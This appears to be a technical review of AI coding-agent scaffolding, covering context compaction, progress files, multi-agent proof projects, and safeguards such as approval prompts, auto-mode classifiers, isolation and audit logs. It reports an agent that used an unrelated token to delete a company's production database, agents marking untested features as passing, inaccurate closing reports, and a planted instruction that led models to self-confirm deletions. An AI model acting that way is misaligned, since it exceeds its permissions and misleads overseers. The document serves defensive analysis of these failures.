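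| Compaction | Anything the summary omits, including user instructions | The original session, if the scaffolding archives it |
| Saving results to files | Everything outside a preview or outline, until it opens the file | The full result, until someone or something deletes the file |

Truncation has to happen before anyone knows which part of a result the agent will need, whereas hiding old results gives the agent several turns to use them first. The agent can sometimes repeat a call to get a hidden result back, but the web page or file may have changed since.

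Files preserve exact output, but the agent has to choose to open them, and GPT models often didn't in the chemistry experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Letting the agent search the report by keyword didn't solve this, as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate with keyword search as with a table of contents.

Many scaffoldings combine these methods. *Metis* (2026) describes one that first removes images, then shortens results, saves them to disk, condenses the middle of the session and finally compacts all of it. The agent can recover a saved result only while the file still exists.

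### Hiding old results compared with summarising

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared hiding old tool output with summarising old turns on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the first condition, SWE-agent kept the tool output from the last ten turns and replaced older output with a short placeholder. In the second, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the last ten intact. In the third, the agent kept its full history. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

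| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

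Hiding old tool output and summarising it each cut costs by 40 percent or more in four of the five setups. Hiding solved about as many tasks as summarising in the first four setups in the paper's table, and five points more in the last. The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduced success, but in its table the drops for Gemini with reasoning are marked as significant under both methods.

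Summaries sometimes made runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 when old results were hidden instead. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7 percent of the cost.

The researchers then combined the methods by hiding old results and summarising only after 43 turns. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7 percent less than hiding alone and 11 percent less than summarising alone. The success rate rose by 2.6 points, or about one task, which could easily be chance.

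The right number of turns of tool output to keep depends on the scaffolding. In OpenHands, another programming agent, keeping only ten turns sharply reduced success, and hiding older output matched summarising only when the researchers kept 58 turns. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, so ten turns contain less useful information. All the tasks were in programming, where tool output is long, so hiding it may save less elsewhere.

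Prompt caching can also cancel the savings, because hiding one more result on every turn invalidates the cache from that result onward. If tool output makes up 84 percent of each turn in the 200-turn example from the first section, and the scaffolding keeps the last ten results, hiding the older ones would leave the total input bill about the same or higher at Anthropic's standard rates, even though later requests would be much shorter. Hiding results in batches would invalidate the cache less often.

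### Letting the model decide when to compact

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested newer models but didn't test hiding. In their standard condition, the scaffolding summarised the history when the context was 80 percent full, keeping the initial instructions and the ten most recent events. In the other condition, the model chose which events to summarise and when, and it could retrieve the originals from an archive kept by the scaffolding. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes the scaffolding they used.

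In the main test, the agent searched long documents to answer 90 questions about US government finances. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 21 to 56 percent when it managed its own context. Kimi K3 gained only two points but used 41 percent fewer input tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 summarised part of its history in only 4 percent of tasks, and at small limits it did worse than with automatic compaction.

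The gains shrank as the limit increased. Automatic compaction may have done badly at 32,000 tokens partly because ten recent events can fill much of such a small window if they contain long documents. The researchers used small limits to imitate longer tasks, so the results may not apply to a real session that fills a million-token window.

Some models compacted too early unless the researchers told them to wait until the context was 85 percent full. Without this instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29 percent full with a 128,000-token limit. At that limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction. For these models, removing information too soon seems to have done more harm than keeping old output in the context.

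Archived originals were useful to some models. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved archived text after 19 percent of its compactions, compared with 7 percent for Kimi K3 and 3 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But if a summary leaves something out, such as an instruction to ask before acting, and gives no sign of the omission, the agent has no obvious reason to search the archive.

### Keeping the user's instructions

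Wang and colleagues also measured how often compaction preserves instructions in general. They inserted 15 instructions, such as a requirement to show drafts before sending, into long chats, agent sessions and research sessions. On average, the methods they tested kept 17 percent. Of the instructions already present in real programming sessions, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the type of session. Each chat also combined an average of 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a model might have treated an instruction from the first conversation as no longer relevant. But retention was also low in the research sessions, which were not combined in this way.

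Summaries kept instructions more often in shorter sessions and when the user marked the instructions as important. A separate list worked much better, keeping more than 90 percent of them. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction to the list, which the scaffolding then added to the summary. In a test with two possible answers, agents followed the instructions 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list and about 54 percent of the time without it, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

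Some scaffoldings already restore certain instructions after compaction. *Harness Engineering* reports that Mistral Vibe puts earlier user messages back into the context. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a scaffolding that adds its standing rules and the current task list again. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the main instruction file in the project's folder, but summarises rules that apply only to certain files and reloads them when the agent next opens a matching file. Putting a rule in the main file as well as in the chat therefore helps it survive compaction.

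The original session is useful to a reviewer even if the agent never opens it again. Hermes, for example, ends the session when it compacts and starts a new one from the summary, so the old text stays on record. But a reviewer also needs the summary. In a case like Yue's, the original session would show that the user told the agent to ask first, and the summary would show whether the agent still had that instruction when it deleted the email.

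## Files that carry a task across several sessions

The scaffolding can end a session and start a new one with an empty context window instead of summarising a long history. In the new session, the agent learns the state of the task by reading files saved in the project folder during earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes such a system for building web applications. In its main example, the agent had to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

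Compaction alone had not been enough. Given only a one-line request, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the application to run again. Later in a project, an agent would see that some features already worked and declare the job finished.

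### What the first session leaves behind

The first session gets a special prompt to prepare the project. It creates four records that every later session uses.

| Record | Contents | Use in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| `feature_list.json` | More than 200 features, each with test steps and a pass mark | Choose an unfinished feature, and mark it as passing after testing it |
| `claude-progress.txt` | A log of what each session did | Read it at the start and add to it at the end |
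| `init.sh` | Commands that start the application | Start the application without working out how |
| Git history | Saved versions of the code (commits), each with a message | Read recent messages, save new work and undo bad changes |

An entry in the feature list looks roughly like this:

```json
{ "category": "functional",
  "description": "User can rename a chat",
  "steps": ["Open a chat", "Choose Rename and type a title",
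            "Check that the sidebar has the new title"],
  "passes": false }
```

Every feature starts as `false`, so the file lists what is still missing from a half-built application. Later sessions may change only the `passes` field, and the prompt strongly warns against removing or editing tests. Anthropic chose JSON, which stores data in labelled fields, after trying other formats. It found that the model was less likely to wrongly change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for text with headings and lists. With JSON, a short program can also easily check that nothing except `passes` has changed, although Anthropic relied on the prompt to enforce this rule.

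### One session from start to end

1. The agent prints the name of the folder it is in, the only place where it may edit files.
2. It reads the progress note, the feature list and the most recent commit messages.
3. It runs `init.sh` to start the application.
4. It opens the application in a browser, starts a chat, sends a message and checks that a response arrives. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
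5. It chooses the most important unfinished feature and works only on that.
6. It tests the feature in the browser as a user would, then changes `passes` to `true`.
7. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress note.

The browser test in step 4 catches faults that the previous session didn't record. The commit in step 7 lets a later session return to a working version if a change goes wrong.

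Starting a new session also saves tokens, because each session begins with no history. In the 200-turn example from the first section, a single session with the tool catalogue uses 33.25 million input tokens. If the same work took ten sessions of 25 turns, with five turns in each spent reading the files and testing the application, the total would be 8.75 million. At Anthropic's standard cache rates, the input bill would fall from the equivalent of 3.7 million full-price tokens to about 1.5 million. The saving over a compacted session would be smaller, because compaction also reduces the input to a single session.

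Step 6 was a response to Claude often marking features as complete without testing them properly. Even when it tested parts of the code or sent requests with `curl`, it could miss that the feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports that browser tools improved results dramatically, although Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used those boxes tended to have more bugs.

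All of these claims rest on the developers' experience. Anthropic gives no success rates, no count of how often agents stopped early before and after the change, no comparison with a version that lacks one of the files, and no numbers to support its preference for JSON. The system was designed for web applications, and Anthropic leaves open how well it would work in other fields.

### Resets and sprints that newer models did without

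Four months later, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reported which of these devices were still useful. Fresh sessions had been essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it rushed to finish as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, and compaction didn't stop this. Opus 4.5 largely didn't rush, so Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote the report, dropped the resets and let each agent work in one continuous session with compaction. This is consistent with the earlier finding that compaction was insufficient for Opus 4.5, because the earlier agent had only a one-line request, whereas this one had a written plan.

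Three agents shared the work. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the application in a browser. They communicated through files. Before each sprint, a block of work on one feature, the generator proposed in writing what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator responded until they agreed. For one sprint they settled on 27 criteria. Such an agreement, written before the code, lets a person see what was supposed to count as finished.

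Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, although one level had a wall that Rajasekaran couldn't get past. The developer judged only one run of each system, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the files from the effects of the planner, the evaluator or the extra spending.

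With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the sprints. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. He kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it. He also kept the evaluator, but had it test only at the end of the generator's work. It found, for example, that the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

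### Shared state for a team of agents

A progress note works when one agent writes at a time. Agents working in parallel also need to know what the others are doing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, using Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check.

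Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Duplicated work also contributed, according to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. The agents made progress after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from the same university. It stores the project as a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a statement into parts, and others can search the graph for unproved parts that are ready to work on. Each statement has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which lets agents find and reuse existing results.

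Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second proof, for which the agents had only general-purpose tools.

| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length | 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |
| Shared state | Prove2Me | Git and a Postgres database |
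| Mathematics supplied | The final theorem and existing Lean projects | 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Human input during the run | Occasional comments on priorities | None |

Each agent in the second team had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. The team therefore had no common folder. Agents stored their proofs in Git and used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A database suits this better than a text file. If two agents read in a file that task 37 is free, both may write their names next to it, and the second can erase the first. In a database, an agent can claim the task like this:

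```
UPDATE tasks SET owner = 'helper-412'
WHERE id = 37 AND owner IS NULL;
```

If another agent has already claimed the task, the command changes nothing, and the agent that ran it can look for other work. Martin also chose a database because Claude could already use its query language.

The second run doesn't show that a database coordinates agents as well as Prove2Me, because the model was newer and the 47 lemmas came from the first proof. The 59 milestones among the 60 statements also gave the team a rough division of the work, which the first team had to develop. The shorter time also reflects the larger team, since 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours is more agent-hours than 100 agents working for 11 days. As a precaution, the scaffolding still sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

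### Experiments with kept records

Controlled experiments have had more mixed results. *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) tested a scaffolding in which a programming agent records its current problem, findings, decisions and unfinished work. The scaffolding prompts the agent to update these records and turns them into a short brief for later decisions.

| Measure | Without the system | With the system |
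|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench, chains of tasks fully completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench, accuracy on clean-up checks | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Five long software tasks, average reward | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE, bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE, unresolved items left behind | 60 | 43 |

On ChainSWE, agents with the system also broke more things that had worked before. The first row is weak evidence because its percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17, or multiples of these, so the gain may be a single chain. The system also searches for code, tests and documentation that a change might affect, and has a separate session look for overlooked evidence. Some of the improvement may come from these additions rather than the records.

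*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared 176 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffolding settings. Letting agents recover text that the scaffolding had removed from the context didn't improve accuracy, and the agents rarely used the option. Anthropic's system avoids part of this problem by telling the agent to read the files first in every session. In Wang's study, planning raised the accuracy of weaker models but mainly reduced costs for stronger ones. Similarly, Rajasekaran found that Opus 4.6 no longer needed sprints, though it still needed the planner.

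Many developers use such files without this kind of evidence. François Zaninotto of the web agency Marmelab examined 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on scaffoldings for programming agents. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test in which one model solved between 68 and 88 percent of 25 tasks, depending on which of eight scaffoldings it ran in. Wang's comparison of individual components had appeared a week earlier, so Zaninotto overstates when he calls the importance of the scaffolding "about the only thing anyone has properly measured". The test he cites compared whole scaffoldings, so it can't show whether their notes help, and the best scaffolding solved only five more tasks than the worst.

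### Checking what the agent wrote

A feature list is much quicker to read than the transcripts of dozens of sessions, and it shows a person what is finished and what comes next. But each `true` in the list is the agent's own assessment, and Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their work even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient by default. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they could be dismissed and approved the work. Rajasekaran revised its prompt several times before he considered its grading reasonable.

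A false entry can mislead the next session as well as the human reader. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, models were less likely to correct a wrong value when the history showed it as already correct. Rajasekaran kept the planner's specification general because a wrong technical detail in it could cause errors throughout the code.

Reviewers can check the list with Git, which works out the differences between versions from the files themselves. The command `git log -p feature_list.json` prints every committed change to the list, including a deleted feature or an easier test step, even if the progress note doesn't mention it. Reviewers can also check whether the commit that marked a feature as passing contains code for that feature, and then repeat the test steps. They also need to read the steps, because the silent button in the music program would pass if the only step for audio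 recording were to check that the button responds.

The commit history is limited evidence of what an agent did, because the agent writes the commit messages and, if it has a shell, can usually edit the tests or rewrite the history. A reviewer may also need a record that the agent can't change.

Nobody has to trust the agents' notes to accept the first Fermat proof. Lean checked the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Anthropic, another program confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But Lean can't check whether the ordinary-language description of an intermediate theorem matches its formal statement. An inaccurate description could send other agents to the wrong result and waste their time, even though it couldn't make the final proof wrong.

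## A deleted production database and the design of approval steps

Git can restore earlier versions of a project's code, but agents also change things that have no version history. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent deleted it with one web request to the hosting company Railway.

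### What happened at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and didn't know that it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting the live database.

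Railway's API didn't require confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate. Crane doesn't mention whether he had set Cursor to require approval before running shell commands.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The rule covered only git commands, and a rule in a prompt can't block a request the agent sends.

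Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental offices to find their bookings missing, and Crane helped reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

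In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the request had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to cover deletions through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited and each one gives full control. Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that Railway's setup made it easiest to create one for the whole account. A token limited to staging should have prevented this deletion. But if PocketOS needed to manage its live system's domains, it needed a token for the live environment, which would probably still have authorised deleting the live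 volume. Preventing that would also require limiting which operations a token allows, which is one of Crane's demands.

### The same deletion as a shell command and as a tool call

The agent ran a shell command of this form, shown here with placeholders for Railway's address and the token:

```
curl -X POST ADDRESS \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer TOKEN" \
  -d '{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'
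```

A named tool for the same operation might take a call like this:

```json
{ "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "environment": "production",
                 "volume_id": "3d2c42fb-..." } }
```

If the scaffolding asks a person to approve the command, they see the word `volumeDelete` near the end and an identifier, but nothing shows that the volume holds the live database. An approval prompt for the tool call can show the action and the environment first.

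The `environment` field could also reveal that an agent is working in the wrong environment. An agent that wrongly assumed it was in staging would enter `staging`, and the server could reject the call because the volume belongs to production. A tool that took only a volume identifier couldn't detect this mismatch. Railway could build the same check into its API, where it would cover both interfaces.

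An automatic rule can easily require approval for every `delete_volume` call in production. A rule for the shell could look for `volumeDelete`, but it would miss the same request inside a script. Checking the web address wouldn't help, because Railway's API receives harmless queries and deletions at the same address.

A general rule against deletion has to cover many more forms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule against permanent deletion, written for a model to apply. It covers `rm`, `unlink`, `rmdir` and database deletions, including those inside a chain of commands, behind `sudo`, on another computer or in a script the agent runs. It also has to exempt deletion commands that appear only in documentation or in a script the agent is still writing.

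Even the exact text of a command may not reveal its effects. As *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out, a system can require approval for a specific shell command but can't infer which files the command will delete. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and compiles the program again. The project's Makefile determines what the command deletes, so the approval prompt would be the same in a folder where it deletes only the build files and in one where it deletes the source code and Git history.

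### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

MCP servers can attach labels to their tools to help scaffoldings decide when to ask. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four, each with a cautious default:

| Label | Meaning if true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | true |
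| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside systems | true |

A scaffolding could use these labels to run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before destructive ones. But the server's developer writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a scaffolding that relied on the label would run it without asking. MCP therefore requires scaffoldings to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company can use the labels on its own servers to set policy, but only network controls or isolation can guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

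*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source scaffoldings and toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 run MCP tools without an approval step. In 39, labelling a tool as destructive makes no difference.

From a sample of 1,000 server repositories, the researchers estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Another 9 percent have one that the model can complete by itself, for instance by adding `confirm=true` to the call. In one test, a list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete an extra note. The instruction didn't mention the confirmation argument, but in 127 of 169 attempts to follow it, the model added the argument and deleted the note. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or an email to the user.

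Yao and colleagues also paired destructive tools with the 25 applications among their scaffoldings. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers this to 47.5 percent. If the 25 applications required approval for every tool not labelled as safe, only 5.4 percent of their pairs would lack it, assuming that servers don't deliberately mislabel tools. The change would also add prompts. Among tools that the researchers' program wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 33 to 83 percent.

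### How carefully people read approval prompts

Extra prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. The latest figure, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are more critical when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

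Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in Claude Code and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

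The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers and may have been less careful. Their review would have added very little to auto mode, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed.

Isolation is another way to reduce permission prompts. If the operating system limits what a command can reach, the scaffolding can run it without asking for approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its own use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm isolation prevented.

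### Errors in automatic approval

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results, which may contain planted instructions, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action.

The share of dangerous actions it misses depends heavily on the test:

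| Test | Missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request, March 2026 | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in server administration, April 2026 | 81% |
| One dangerous command per tester, August 2026 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements, August 2026 | 7% |

The 81 percent comes from outside researchers, as reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes in that test were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Anthropic published the other four figures. The sample had only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

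In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't authorised it to overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

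In March, Anthropic gave examples of actions that auto mode should block. In one, much like the PocketOS case, an agent gets a login error and searches configuration files for other tokens. PocketOS used Cursor, so auto mode wasn't involved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Narrow tools or an isolated shell

One way to control agents is to give them named tools and narrow credentials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and tool servers. For every call, the gateway sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and the arguments to a program that applies the company's policy. Tools that only read data run automatically. Tools that prepare a proposal, such as a pull request or a dry run, also run automatically because a person reviews the result. Tools that directly change production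 need approval.

Railway recommends its own MCP server for similar reasons. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that never need to be on disk. An agent can still misuse any destructive tool in the server's fixed set, and if it also has a shell, it can bypass the set with a token it finds elsewhere, like the one at PocketOS. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

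The alternative is to keep the shell but limit what its commands can reach. In Claude Code's optional isolation, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds, and can connect only to approved hosts. The operating system applies these limits to every program that a command starts, so hiding an operation in a script doesn't avoid them. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell that also tracks where data came from and checks its policy when a command writes a file or uses the network.

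Isolation has gaps too. According to Anthropic, isolated commands can read credential files by default, and MCP servers and Claude's built-in file tools run outside the isolation. Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command without isolation, unless the user turns this option off.

These defaults might not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. The agent could still have read the token, and a developer whose staging system runs on Railway would probably have approved connections to Railway. Claude Code can hide a token by giving commands a placeholder and inserting the real value only in requests to approved hosts. This makes the token harder to leak, but a deletion request to Railway would still carry the token's full permissions.

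*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A tool gateway can recognise the deletion of a production volume, but it can't control a shell that bypasses it. The operating system can control the shell's access to files and connections, but it can't distinguish a harmless request to Railway from a deletion. Narrow credentials work with both approaches because the service itself refuses the request. A token that permitted only domain changes would have stopped the deletion whether it came from a tool, a shell or a script.

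### Previews, undo and delays

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that tries out shell commands before approving them:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It summarises the changed files, attempted connections and any credentials the command read.
4. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
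5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks where a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
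| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Agent sees its file changes afterwards and can undo them | 35.3% | – |
| Caper in Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own scaffolding | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so the table doesn't show how auto mode performs with Anthropic's models. The comparison with Caper in Claude Code is still fair, because both used the same models. Running the command also worked better than having the approving model predict its effects. With prediction alone, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the system blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions.

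Caper can restore only local files. In a case like PocketOS, its report would show an attempted connection to Railway but not that the volume held the live database. The service has to provide a preview of changes to its own resources. Railway's dashboard, for example, shows pending changes together, such as removing a database, before the user applies them.

Reversible deletion protects data even if nobody judged the request correctly beforehand. This is important because agents act quickly. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Railway's 48-hour window for recovering data now applies to deletions from both the dashboard and the API. Such a window would also help when an agent has lost an instruction to wait, as Yue believed hers had. But someone has to notice the loss in time. Crane contacted Railway within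 ten minutes, but a company might not notice for weeks that a rarely used archive was gone. The agent's credentials also must not allow it to empty the recycle bin or shorten the window.

When an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email or a payment, a service can hold it for a set time so that a person can cancel it. Holding an action delays legitimate work, so it suits large payments and mass emails better than routine messages. The hold has to come before any data is sent, because a password can't be recalled once an agent has sent it to someone else.

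## Checking afterwards what an agent did

An undo window helps only if someone finds out in time what the agent did. Suppose an agent opened the "Fix date parsing" pull request from the first section during the night, and a reviewer looks into it the next morning. The reviewer may have a history of shell commands, a log of tool calls, GitHub's own records and the agent's closing report.

### Four records of one pull request

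| Record | Who acted | Arguments | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell history | The computer account that ran the command | The text of the command | Nothing, unless someone also saved the output | Nothing |
| Tool-call log | The agent and session, if the log includes them | Every named field, if the developer stores arguments | The server's response, if the developer stores results | Nothing |
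| GitHub's records | The account whose credential the agent used | The values GitHub received | The pull request, with its branches and commits | Only what the agent wrote in the description |
| Closing report | The agent | Whatever the agent mentions | The agent's own account | The agent's own explanation |

If the agent used the shell, the history has one line, the `gh pr create` command from the first section. The command doesn't include the repository or the branch, so the reviewer has to work out which folder the agent was in and which branch was active. By default, Bash, a common shell, saves a history only for interactive sessions, so the list of an agent's commands usually comes from the scaffolding.

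A script hides more. The agent could write this one and run it as `./open-prs.sh`:

```
for repo in $(cat repos.txt); do
  gh pr create --repo "$repo" --head fix-dates \
    --title "Fix date parsing" --body "Accepts 29 February"
done
```

The history has one line whether `repos.txt` lists one repository or fifty. To find out how many repositories the script acted on, the reviewer needs the script and `repos.txt` as they were when it ran.

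A tool-call log has labelled fields. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an entry for each tool call. For the pull request, it could include these fields:

```
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             create_pull_request
gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_81
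gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   { "owner": "octocat", "repo": "hello-world", ... }
gen_ai.tool.call.result      { ... }
```

The last two fields are off by default because arguments and results may contain sensitive data. Without them, the reviewer can see that the agent called `create_pull_request`, but not in which repository or whether the call succeeded.

Even a full log entry shows only the response that came back. If the connection drops after GitHub has created a pull request, the log shows an error even though the pull request exists. A log can also list a failure as a success. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, warns that this happens when a log counts only protocol errors, because MCP returns a failed tool run as an ordinary result with an error flag.

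GitHub records the pull request whether the agent used a tool, a command or a script. But an agent often works with its user's credential, and GitHub may then attribute the pull request to the user. Giving the agent its own account would distinguish its actions from the user's. GitHub also can't record what the agent did elsewhere, such as which local files it read before deciding on the change.

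The agent's closing report is the easiest record to read but the least reliable. In one run by Alier Forment and colleagues, the agent reported the correct file count although it had never applied the patch. But a closing report can reveal a problem that the other measures miss, as it did with the faulty credential in the same experiment.

A reviewer would also look for the agent's reasons in the report and in any reasoning in the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The user's original request is stronger evidence of what the agent was supposed to do.

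### What MCP requires and what others add

An MCP tool call has a name and labelled arguments, so a program can store and search it without interpreting shell syntax. Supporters of MCP sometimes argue that it therefore gives better audit records than a shell, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to store the calls.

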